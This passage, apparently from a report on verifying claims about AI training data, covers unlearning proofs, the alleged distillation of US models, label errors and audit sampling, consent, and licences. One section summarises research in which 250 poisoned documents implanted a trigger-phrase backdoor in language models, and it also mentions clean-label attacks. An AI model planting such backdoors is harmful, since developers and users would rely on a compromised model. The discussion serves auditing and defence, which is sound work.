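Other researchers have changed what the developer has to prove. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning with defences against two known ways of forging batches. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a statistical test of the model's outputs instead of comparing the model with a retrained one, which an auditor usually doesn't have. The test could support a claim about how the model now behaves, but it would not show that the developer had deleted the patient's image or its copies of the old weights.

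### The dispute over distilled models

In 2026 the United States and China argued publicly over whether Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a wide scale. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already noticed by 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

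In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that named those three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, breaking the American companies' terms of use and hiding behind proxies. They also said DeepSeek had used the material to train its R1 and V3 models.

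China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as calling the allegations groundless. The ministry also called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and the US agencies accept that it can be legitimate. The two sides therefore disagree about what the six companies did and whether they were entitled to do it. Training records could help answer only the first question.

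The accusation has several parts, which need different evidence:

| What the accusers have to show | Evidence that could show it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain accounts collected a great many answers | Logs of requests and answers | The American companies |
| Those accounts were working for the named developers | Payment and network records, or statements by staff | The American companies, resellers and the developers |
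| The developers trained on the answers | The training data with a record of the run, or a canary found in the finished model | The developers, or whoever planted the canary |

The American companies are well placed to show that the requests happened. They could sign their logs to show that nobody had altered them since, but the signatures would not identify the customer behind a proxy or show what the customer did with the answers. A developer might have collected the answers only to compare its own model with a rival's.

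Similar behaviour is weak evidence of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant. They tried their order-based test on adapted copies of a model, but not on separate models trained on its outputs. People also post chatbots' answers online, so a developer could train on some of them without ever sending the chatbot a request.

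A canary would be stronger evidence. An American company could give suspected accounts one of many harmless wordings, chosen at random, and later test whether a Chinese model was unusually likely to produce it. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that developers watermark their outputs to detect competitors who train on them. The test would be sound only if the wording had not reached the developer some other way. This is hard to guarantee because a proxy service may have many customers, any of whom could publish an answer.

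The accused companies would find it harder to prove their innocence. They would need complete records for each disputed model and any model it started from, and would have to let the American companies search the data for answers their models had given. DeepSeek released R1 and V3 before Liu and Sharma published their system, so it would have to rely on whatever records it kept at the time. If a search found thousands of answers that only the suspected accounts had received, the developer would find it hard to deny training on them. If it found none, the developer might still have reworded the answers before using them.

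## Whether the data and labels fit their description

Even if the X-ray developer proves that the training run used all 100,000 of its images and no others, someone still has to check the labels, and first needs to know what would make a label correct.

### What makes a label correct

Some labels state a fact that a further test can check. The label "lung cancer" is correct if the patient had lung cancer on the day of the scan, regardless of what the radiologist thought or what a later test finds. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue, usually settles the question, though it sometimes misses a tumour.

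Other labels record a judgement on which experts differ. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), Wei, Flanders and colleagues had 17 chest radiologists review 1,000 X-rays, with three reading each image. They then measured how well individual radiologists agreed with the majority, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score was 0.81 for hiatal hernia but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, a common sign of pneumonia that appears as a pale patch where something other than air fills part of the lung. These scores slightly overstate agreement, because each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists looked for a partly collapsed lung in 500 X-rays. All five saw one in 32 images and all five saw none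 in 200, but they disagreed on the other 268.

A third kind of label depends on a convention. A comment is "toxic" if it breaks the rules that the labelling team adopted, and another team could reasonably adopt different ones. Labels for photographs can depend on such rules too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the best-known collection for testing image classifiers. They had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a toy or a gun, and they revised their rules repeatedly as they worked.

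For labels that record people's preferences, the measured error rate depends partly on how strict the checker is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of paired chatbot answers, where people had marked the better answer in each pair. One AI judge called 191 of the test labels wrong. At least two of three judges agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38.

In each case there is something a developer could truthfully sign:

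| Label | Statement the developer could sign |
|---|---|
| "Lung cancer" | "This label matches the pathology report on tissue from the same patient, four days after the scan" |
| "Airspace opacity" | "Three radiologists read this image separately, and two of them marked an opacity" |
| "Toxic" | "Four of five labellers marked this comment toxic under version 3 of the attached guidelines" |

The developer can document the events reported in all three statements. The pathology report is also strong evidence that the label is correct. The radiologists' votes are weaker evidence, but they show the hospital how close the decision was. The developer's "pneumonia" labels are awkward because the radiologists inferred a fact about the patient from an image.

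### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the standard early measurement of label errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples with labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

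The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The average was at least 3.3%, and could be higher because nobody checked the examples the program had not flagged.

Later checks of ImageNet show how loose that minimum was. Northcutt and colleagues found 5.8% of its validation labels wrong, while Volkov and colleagues found about 12%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) put the figure at 11.1% using Volkov's annotations and 15.7% using an older relabelling. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. The checks covered the same image files but differed in how thoroughly people looked and which rules they applied.

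Anyone can verify a copy of CIFAR-100, an image collection by the computer scientist Alex Krizhevsky, because its official page lists an MD5 hash beside each download. A copy that matches is the file Krizhevsky published, including the 585 of 10,000 test labels that Northcutt's workers rejected. Stable files can help errors spread. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that publishers freeze labels at release and that later benchmarks copy them, "errors and all".

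Expert-written collections have problems too. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, not the question or answer. Even so, the models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version. The team works for Alibaba, whose models were among those tested, but rival models gained about as much.

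Errors are just as common in some training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a solution is right. AI reviewers judged that the tests for 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%, would reject correct solutions. Repairs provided some of the evidence for this judgment. When the researchers added the missing requirement to a task's description, a model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. Its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

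An audit's error rate depends heavily on how the auditor chose the items. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each reviewed by three experts. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of them that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of those 138 were flawed, but The Decoder reported that figure as a share of the whole benchmark. Problems that good models fail are more likely to be faulty than the rest. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet and found that 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong were mislabeled. A signed error rate therefore means little unless the signed statement also covers how the auditor selected the items.

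### What 300 random images can show

The simplest sound method is to draw images at random and have someone label them again. Suppose the hospital's expert relabels 300 of the 100,000 X-rays and finds no errors. If a share p of all the labels is wrong, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, the chance is 4.9%. A dataset with 1% or more wrong labels would show at least one error about 95% of the time, so the hospital can put the 95% upper limit near 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives almost the same answer. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses this kind of limit for a set of test questions. People read 119 items that an independent grader had passed and found no defects, so the paper puts the grader's miss rate at no more than about 2.5%.

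The limit still allows 1,000 wrong labels in the developer's collection. It also depends on three assumptions.

The upper limit on the error rate holds only if the items are drawn independently. *VeRA* (2026) reports no errors in 209 computer-generated mathematics problems, which gives a limit of 1.4%. But many of the problems came in families of variants that shared a program for computing the answer, so one mistake in a program could affect several problems. Counting each family once leaves 149 items and raises the limit to 2.0%.

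The expert also has to recognise errors when she sees them. If she notices only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. She also has to work independently of the first reader. Two radiologists who checked public X-ray labels for *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reached opposite verdicts on 24 of 120 images from one collection and 23 of 120 from another. If specialists normally differ that often, 300 readings with no disagreement would be a reason to ask whether the expert had seen the first reader's labels.

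When errors do turn up, measuring their rate takes more work. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, of the kind that can determine what landowners earn for conservation. An auditor using a conventional formula that makes few assumptions would need 4,154 expert reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points. The paper's method typically needed 603. It directs more reviews to the groups of records where labels are most uncertain, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

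They also found that the error rate alone can mislead. The submitted labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, and the experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94, so the original was 65% too high. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common and similar animals barely changes the score. The hospital should likewise estimate separately how often the developer's labels miss pneumonia and how often they report it falsely, using a separate sample for each.

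### Agreement is not truth

Developers often report how well their labellers agreed. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the scale on which Wei and colleagues measured their radiologists, corrects for this. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

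Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two sources agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each source uses each label.

Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, supply the numbers for an example. MIMIC-CXR is a large public collection of chest X-rays, and its labels come from programs that read the radiologists' written reports. The team had radiologists examine 2,160 of the studies for an enlarged heart and compared the results:

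| | Program: enlarged | Program: not enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: enlarged | 14 | 1,066 |
| Radiologists: not enlarged | 2 | 1,078 |

The program and the radiologists agree on 14 + 1,078 = 1,092 studies, so pₒ = 1,092/2,160, or 0.5056. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in exactly half of the studies, so chance agreement is 0.5 however often the program labels a heart enlarged. This gives κ = 0.0056/0.5 = 0.011, which is almost no agreement beyond chance.

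MIMIC-CXR has labels from two such programs, CheXpert and NegBio, which gave identical results on this finding. Their kappa is therefore 1, a perfect score, although both missed 1,066 of the 1,080 enlarged hearts. A developer could truthfully sign a statement that two separate programs agreed on every one of these labels. The programs had mostly read the reports correctly. In 1,011 of the missed cases, the report did not mention an enlarged heart, perhaps because the doctor was concerned with something more urgent.

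Agreement was better for fluid around the lungs, with a kappa of 0.32, so the result for enlarged hearts does not extend to every label in the collection. The team also treated "not mentioned" as "not enlarged", which a more careful user might not do, and its radiologists could be wrong about some hearts.

To check more than whether labellers agree, an auditor needs a source that doesn't share their weaknesses. For a label about the heart, this could be an ultrasound scan. Volkov and colleagues traced an ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which supported relabelling the snake as a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly the same. For pneumonia, the hospital could compare labels with laboratory results, but doctors usually order those tests for sicker patients, whose X-rays may be easier to read. A good match on tested patients might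 not hold for the others. A label like "toxic" has no outside standard, so the auditor can only check whether the labellers followed their rules.

### Signing the audit

The auditor can sign the relabelling as well. One way to make it checkable is this:

1. The developer publishes the Merkle root of its images and labels, which fixes the dataset.
2. Somebody outside the company then supplies a random number, for example from a public lottery draw.
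3. A program hashes this number together with each record's position, sorts the records by the result, and takes the first 300.
4. Radiologists who have not seen the labels read the 300 images and sign their readings.
5. The auditor signs the root, the random number, the instructions, the readings and the number of disagreements.

Anyone with the list of records can repeat the third step and confirm that nobody picked the easy images. *MisleadQA* (2026) describes a similar selection. The team ranked test questions by SHA-256 hash with a stated starting number, fixed a sample of 150 before checking began, and found one faulty item.

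Using an outside random number to pick the sample matters because a developer that knew where its errors were and chose the number itself could keep trying until it found a sample with no errors. If 1% of the labels are wrong, about one in every 20 samples of 300 contains no errors, so this would take about 20 tries.

The auditor's signature attests that certain people followed certain instructions on certain items and reported a certain result. That would still be true if the radiologists had been careless. The procedure can also leave out what matters most. The MisleadQA checkers, for example, assumed that the source facts were correct and examined only how the team had turned them into questions. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its audit of 400 items, which "does not establish correctness of every corpus label".

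An audit can run without testing anything. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check that was meant to reformat benchmark questions and see whether the models' answers changed, but a programming error, since fixed, kept the reformatting from reaching the models. On two benchmarks, every "changed" question was identical to the original. A signed log would still have accurately recorded that the check ran.

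### Authentic data that do harm

The errors described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also write training data to make a model misbehave, which researchers call poisoning. A poisoned web page can be authentic, since it contains exactly what its author put there.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, as many researchers had assumed. If so, the largest models would be very hard to poison. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for larger models. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

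The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The team also found that the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning mattered much more than their share of the data.

Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. The result is still good evidence that poisoned data can implant a backdoor even when it makes up a very small share of the training data.

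If the developer hashes the data only after collecting them, the hash covers the 250 poisoned documents like all the others and doesn't reveal them. Random sampling is also unlikely to find them. If the other documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 300 would include a poisoned one about once in 2,000 tries. Even checking every label can fail. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes "clean label" attacks, in which the poisoned items have labels that a human inspector would accept as correct.

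Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* responds to the experiment by calling for a national provenance system to prove that training data are "clean, verified, and auditable". If someone found a poisoned document, provenance records would let the developer look up its source and remove everything else from there. Provenance records could also be used to restrict who can contribute. But to find out whether the data are clean, someone has to examine the text, for instance with filters before training, and test the finished model for backdoors. Souly and colleagues list both as work still to do.

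### Who did the labelling

A developer may also be wrong, or lie, about who produced its labels. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated, using keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text, that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The share may have been lower for other work at the time, because this task suited language models unusually well, but models have improved greatly since. A company that bought these summaries could have signed a false statement in good faith that people wrote them.

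Other false accounts exaggerate how much work was done. A chemist at a Massachusetts drug laboratory certified samples she had not tested, and American regulators accused the company IntelliVision of overstating how many faces it had trained on.

An honest description can still leave out important details. Radiologists approved the labels on the X-rays that Wei and colleagues published, but a language model had drafted those labels from written reports. On 619 of the 1,000 images, most of the radiologists disagreed with the draft. The 200 published images come from the other 381, on which at least two of the three radiologists fully agreed with it. Wei and colleagues explain all this, but the summary "labelled by radiologists" would leave out both the drafting and the selection.

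Machine labels are sometimes better. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compares a language model's labels for chest CT scans with the collection's existing ones. In a sample of 100 cases where the two differed, radiologists agreed with the language model about 74% of the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone now labels photographs better than untrained crowd workers.

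The hospital should still care who did the work, because that affects how strongly agreement suggests the labels are right. If two radiologists both accept suggestions from the same model, their matching labels may repeat one mistake, as the two programs did with the enlarged hearts. Asking each radiologist to sign her labels with a personal key would not reveal this, since she could sign a suggestion she had barely read. The hospital would learn more from a record of what she saw before she answered and of any draft she changed.

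## Whether consent and licences are valid

A second radiologist can check an X-ray's label by looking at the image again, but not whether the patient consented to its use, because the image is the same either way. Similarly, an e-book licensed from its publisher and a copy from a pirate library can be identical files with the same hash, so the hash doesn't show whether the developer had permission. Shen and colleagues point out that the finished model's answers cannot reveal whether the developer asked anyone for consent. Checking consent or a licence therefore requires finding out what people were told, what they agreed to and what has happened since.

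### What makes consent valid

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the best-known conditions for valid consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it through a statement or a clear action, so a box that the clinic ticked in advance does not count. The organisation using the data must be able to prove that it obtained consent. Consent to use health data, such as X-rays, must also be explicit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection law has similar conditions and voids any part of a consent that goes further than the stated purpose requires.

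Suppose the clinics that supplied the X-ray developer keep a record for each patient, containing a hash of the consent form, the patient's answers, the date and a digital signature. Even if every record is intact, each condition stays partly open:

| Condition | What the signed record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The patient was informed | Which notice came with the form | Whether the notice was accurate, and whether she understood it |
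| She was free to refuse | She answered "yes" | What would have happened if she had answered "no" |
| The consent covers this use | The purposes listed on the form | Whether training a commercial product is one of them |
| She had the right to give it | The name on the form | Whether that person was the patient, or could decide for the patient |
| It is still in force | The date of the signature | Whether she has withdrawn it since |

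Indian law requires a consent notice to make sense on its own and to be in English or one of the languages listed in the country's constitution. A clinic can log that it gave a patient the Tamil version, but it has to ask her to find out whether she reads Tamil.

The best evidence that patients could refuse is that some did. If a clinic's own records show that 8% refused and received the same care, the others probably could have refused too. The developer's 100,000 records cannot show this because they include only people who agreed. Under the GDPR, consent is also suspect where one side has much more power, or where a provider makes a service conditional on consent to something the service doesn't need. Both problems may apply when a patient in pain is asked for consent at a reception desk.

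Old data make the third condition difficult. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers can train these models on decades of repurposed public datasets, which different teams collected for different purposes. A patient who agreed to "medical research" in 2009 may or may not have agreed to a product that a company sells to hospitals. Lawyers can read the same authentic form and disagree about this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* interprets the Indian law strictly, treating model training as a new purpose that needs fresh consent unless one of the law's listed exceptions applies.

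### Consent can end

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Suppose a patient consents in January, the developer signs the statement "the patients consented" in March and trains the model in April, and the patient withdraws in May. The statement was true when the developer signed it, and her consent still covers the April training. The signature remains valid after she withdraws, but the developer can no longer rely on her consent to train the next version. If each of the 100,000 images comes from a different patient and one patient in 1,000 withdraws each year, about 100 consents will have ended within a year.

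Certificate issuers handle a similar problem by publishing revocations. A developer could keep a register of withdrawals and, before each training run, sign a new statement that none of the run's images were on the register that day. This would cover only withdrawals recorded in the register. If the patient told her clinic she was withdrawing consent and the clinic told nobody, the statement would be true but her image would still be in the run.

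*Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) argues that one-time consent is poorly suited to health data whose users and purposes keep changing. It points to "dynamic consent", which lets people continue to control how others use their data. Dynamic consent works as long as the data stay where the organisers can reach them.

Under the consent form for *HABIT* (2026), a set of videos for training robots, if a participant withdraws before publication, the team deletes all video and derived data containing that person, including backups. If the participant withdraws after publication, the team removes their recordings from the copies it controls within 14 business days and leaves them out of later releases. It cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Those copies would still match the original release exactly, while including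 recordings of a person who no longer consents.

### When the developer does not rely on consent

European law sometimes allows organisations to use personal data without consent. Many AI developers rely on "legitimate interest", which applies if the organisation's purpose is lawful, the use is necessary, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the organisation's. Using health data requires a further justification, such as explicit consent or the rules for scientific research.

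The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should apply the legitimate-interest test to AI models. They should consider, among other things, whether people could reasonably have expected their data to be used this way. That depends on what they were told, where the data came from and what privacy settings the source offered.

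The Opinion also applies to a hospital that buys a model somebody else trained. If personal data remain in the model, the hospital should make its own appropriate check that the developer built it lawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check may need to be.

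A signed statement from the developer would help with this check but would not complete it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. According to the EDPB, regulators may take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive. Under the Opinion, a "mere assertion" that a model is anonymous is not enough either. The developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model is insignificant. If it can, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, even if the training was unlawful. A regulator that finds unlawful training can order the developer to erase some of the data, the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate.

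European courts and lawmakers have since moved towards legitimate interest. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne refused, in interim proceedings, to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. That November the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interest for AI, subject to safeguards. Such a change could make some training lawful without consent, but a claim that patients consented would still be false if they hadn't.

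### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, asked a founder of the dating site OkCupid for large sets of users' photos. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that OkCupid's operator handed over nearly three million photos, with demographic and location data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with service providers, business partners and related companies, in response to legal demands, or after telling users and letting them opt out. The FTC said none of these applied.

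Clarifai could have hashed every photo on arrival, and OkCupid's president and chief technology officer, who took part in the transfer, could have signed a record of the delivery. Those checks would all pass today, because OkCupid did send the files. If the FTC is right, OkCupid did not have permission from the people in the photos, and the checks would not reveal that. A licence would have been harder to produce, because OkCupid made no formal agreement with Clarifai and set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos. OkCupid later told users that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. It could have signed that statement too, and the signature would have been valid even though OkCupid had sent Clarifai their photos.

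Investigators took years to establish the facts. They began after a 2019 newspaper story, and the FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information. The parties settled in March 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices and lasts 20 years. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order does not require anyone to delete anything, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

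Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). On 16 April it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never passed the data to others. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long they had been used. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

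The certificate shows that Clarifai made a definite statement to a regulator on a known date. The statement deserves some weight because knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime in the United States. But an outsider cannot tell from the certificate whether a copy of the data survives in an old backup, and examining the weights of Clarifai's current models would not settle that question. According to Reuters, Clarifai gave its assurance about models to a politician's office, not in the certificate. It is unclear whether "models trained on the data" would include a later model trained on an earlier one's outputs. An auditor with access to Clarifai's storage and training records could reduce these doubts. Even complete deletion would not supply the consent that was missing for more than eleven years.

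### What a licence label is worth

A licence is permission from a rightholder, usually with conditions. Developers often learn the terms of a dataset or model from a short label on its download page, such as "MIT" or "Apache-2.0". Both of these licences allow almost any use.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early large audit of such labels, examined 44 popular collections of text for fine-tuning language models, containing 1,858 datasets. Lawyers and machine-learning researchers looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data, not to the accompanying code. They recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required anyone who adapted the data to keep the same terms. More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face labels the team analysed, 66% indicated a different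 category of use from the creators' own licence, and many were more permissive.

The team's research reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to 30%, but it could recover only what the creators had said about their own datasets. Mahari and colleagues caution that a creator who collected other people's text may not have the right to license it.

Three years later, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with its owner. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache-2.0 label and is part of 1,656 applications in the study. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms.

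When every item in a chain had a licence, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time. "Share-alike" terms, which require derivatives to carry similar conditions, did so only 4.7% of the time.

These figures are good evidence that users can learn little from a label about what the original owners asked for, but weaker evidence of lawbreaking. Jewitt and colleagues tracked labels, not legal status, and share-alike terms bind a model only if the law treats it as a derivative of its training data, which is disputed. Some training may need no licence. When authors sued Anthropic, an American court held that training on their books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, had circulated with an MIT licence label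 that no rightholder had authorised.

Even an authorised label may be incomplete. The permissive licences require anyone who passes on a work to include the licence text, yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets and 95.8% of the models it audited lacked the full text. Signing one of these datasets or models would protect the label from tampering but would not supply the missing text.

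### Adobe's licensed images

When Adobe launched its image generator Firefly in 2023, it promoted it as safe for commercial use. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on licensed pictures from its marketplace, Adobe Stock, and on openly licensed and public-domain works. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them by rival systems such as Midjourney. Contributors had made these images and uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepted AI images. Adobe replied that they were a very small share of the training images, and that it screened every submission to Stock for trademarks, recognisable characters, references to artists' names and the like.

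Adobe's claim was true in a contractual sense, because contributors had accepted terms that gave Adobe rights to use their pictures. Unlike consent under the GDPR, a licence can cover a use that the signer never thought of, provided its wording is broad enough. Some contributors complained that they had not expected their work to train an image generator, but that alone would not make the licence invalid.

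But many customers probably understood "licensed" to mean that Firefly had learned only from work whose creators had granted permission. This was doubtful for the Midjourney pictures, because artists were already suing Midjourney for training on their work without permission, and Adobe's screening examined the pictures, not the training data of the system that made them. The uploaders may also have had little to license, since the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in images that a machine generates without enough human authorship. Adobe could have signed the hash of every image and every contributor agreement without revealing any of this. A more informative statement would have given the share of AI images and named the systems that produced them.

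### Permissions that machines can read

Developers cannot contact the owner of every web page, so several groups have designed machine-readable signals that owners can use to permit or refuse use of their work. These signals matter legally in the EU, where copyright law lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for data unless the rightholder has reserved that use. Rightholders make this reservation for online works by machine-readable means, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect it.

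Some statements about training permission are attached to the file itself. C2PA's media credentials originally had an entry for this, which the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has since taken over. It lets a signer mark data mining, AI training and other uses as allowed, not allowed or constrained. The signature makes changes to the entry detectable, but anyone can strip the credentials from a copy. Someone who copied a photographer's picture could sign it with their own certificate and mark training as "allowed". The signature would identify that person but wouldn't show that they had the right to give permission.

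Other signals apply to a web address. The most common is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid. In 2025 the IETF, which sets internet standards, formed a working group to agree on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use and on ways to attach those preferences to web content, including through robots.txt. Technical enforcement is outside the group's remit. A signal for an address covers everything published there, although the site's owner may not own all of it.

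The site's owner often has not chosen the signal either. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026. Depending on the country, 0.70% to 3.82% of them opted out of AI training. Default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15 to 20% of the opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, 71% in Slovakia and 78% in the Czech Republic.

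Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a service for building online shops. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that between early August and mid-September 2026, 23 gained the same line refusing AI training, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all of them in one update. Opt-outs that were on by default appeared on 60 to 95% of a platform's sites, compared with at most 2.1% for those that owners had to switch on.

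The Czech and Slovak percentages probably overstate the role of platforms. Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, platform defaults accounted for 30% of opt-outs, not 71%. That is still a large share, and Lawenda notes that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

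The same doubt applies when a site has no opt-out. If St Anne's, the hospital that refused to share its X-rays, has a teaching website without one, perhaps nobody there knew the setting existed. A developer can prove that it saw no refusal by logging the robots.txt file it found and the time it looked. But the log would not be evidence that the hospital agreed, and still less that the patients did, since patients don't express choices about their X-rays through a hospital's robots.txt.

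### Contributors who sign for themselves

One remedy would be to let contributors make their own attestations. For example, a doctor could sign a statement that she wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in a medical chatbot. She is the authority on whether she agreed, and the relying party would hear it from her instead of through a chain of companies. She could later sign a withdrawal with the same key.

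A textbook author's agreement may not be enough to license a chapter, because textbook authors often transfer their copyright to the publisher. If developers pay for each contribution, some people will sign for chapters they did not write. Even the real author cannot know whether the developer used the chapter. A sound record would combine the author's agreement with the publisher's permission and the developer's evidence about the training run.

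Patients would find this harder than authors would. A public signature beside an X-ray could reveal who the patient was. The clinic could give each patient an anonymous key, but then only the clinic could confirm that the key belonged to the right person. Few patients would look after a key for years. If the clinic kept the keys instead, a valid signature would show only that someone with access to its system had used the key. Patients can also sign digital forms carelessly, just as they can paper forms.

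An auditor could learn more by talking to the patients. She could pick 300 of the consent records at random, as she would to check labels, and have the clinics put her in touch with those patients. She would ask what they were told, whether they felt able to refuse, and whether they still agreed. If 240 replied and all confirmed their consent, she would still not know whether the other 60 would have done the same, and people who never understood the form might be especially likely to ignore a letter about it.

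## Whether the model can do what is claimed

Suppose the X-ray developer's labels are right and its patients consented. The hospital still doesn't know whether the model works. The developer's claim that the model "finds 95% of pneumonias" could mean any of the following:

- This model found 95% of the pneumonias in a particular set of test images.
- That test measures the ability to find pneumonia.
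- The model will find about 95% of pneumonias among the hospital's own patients.

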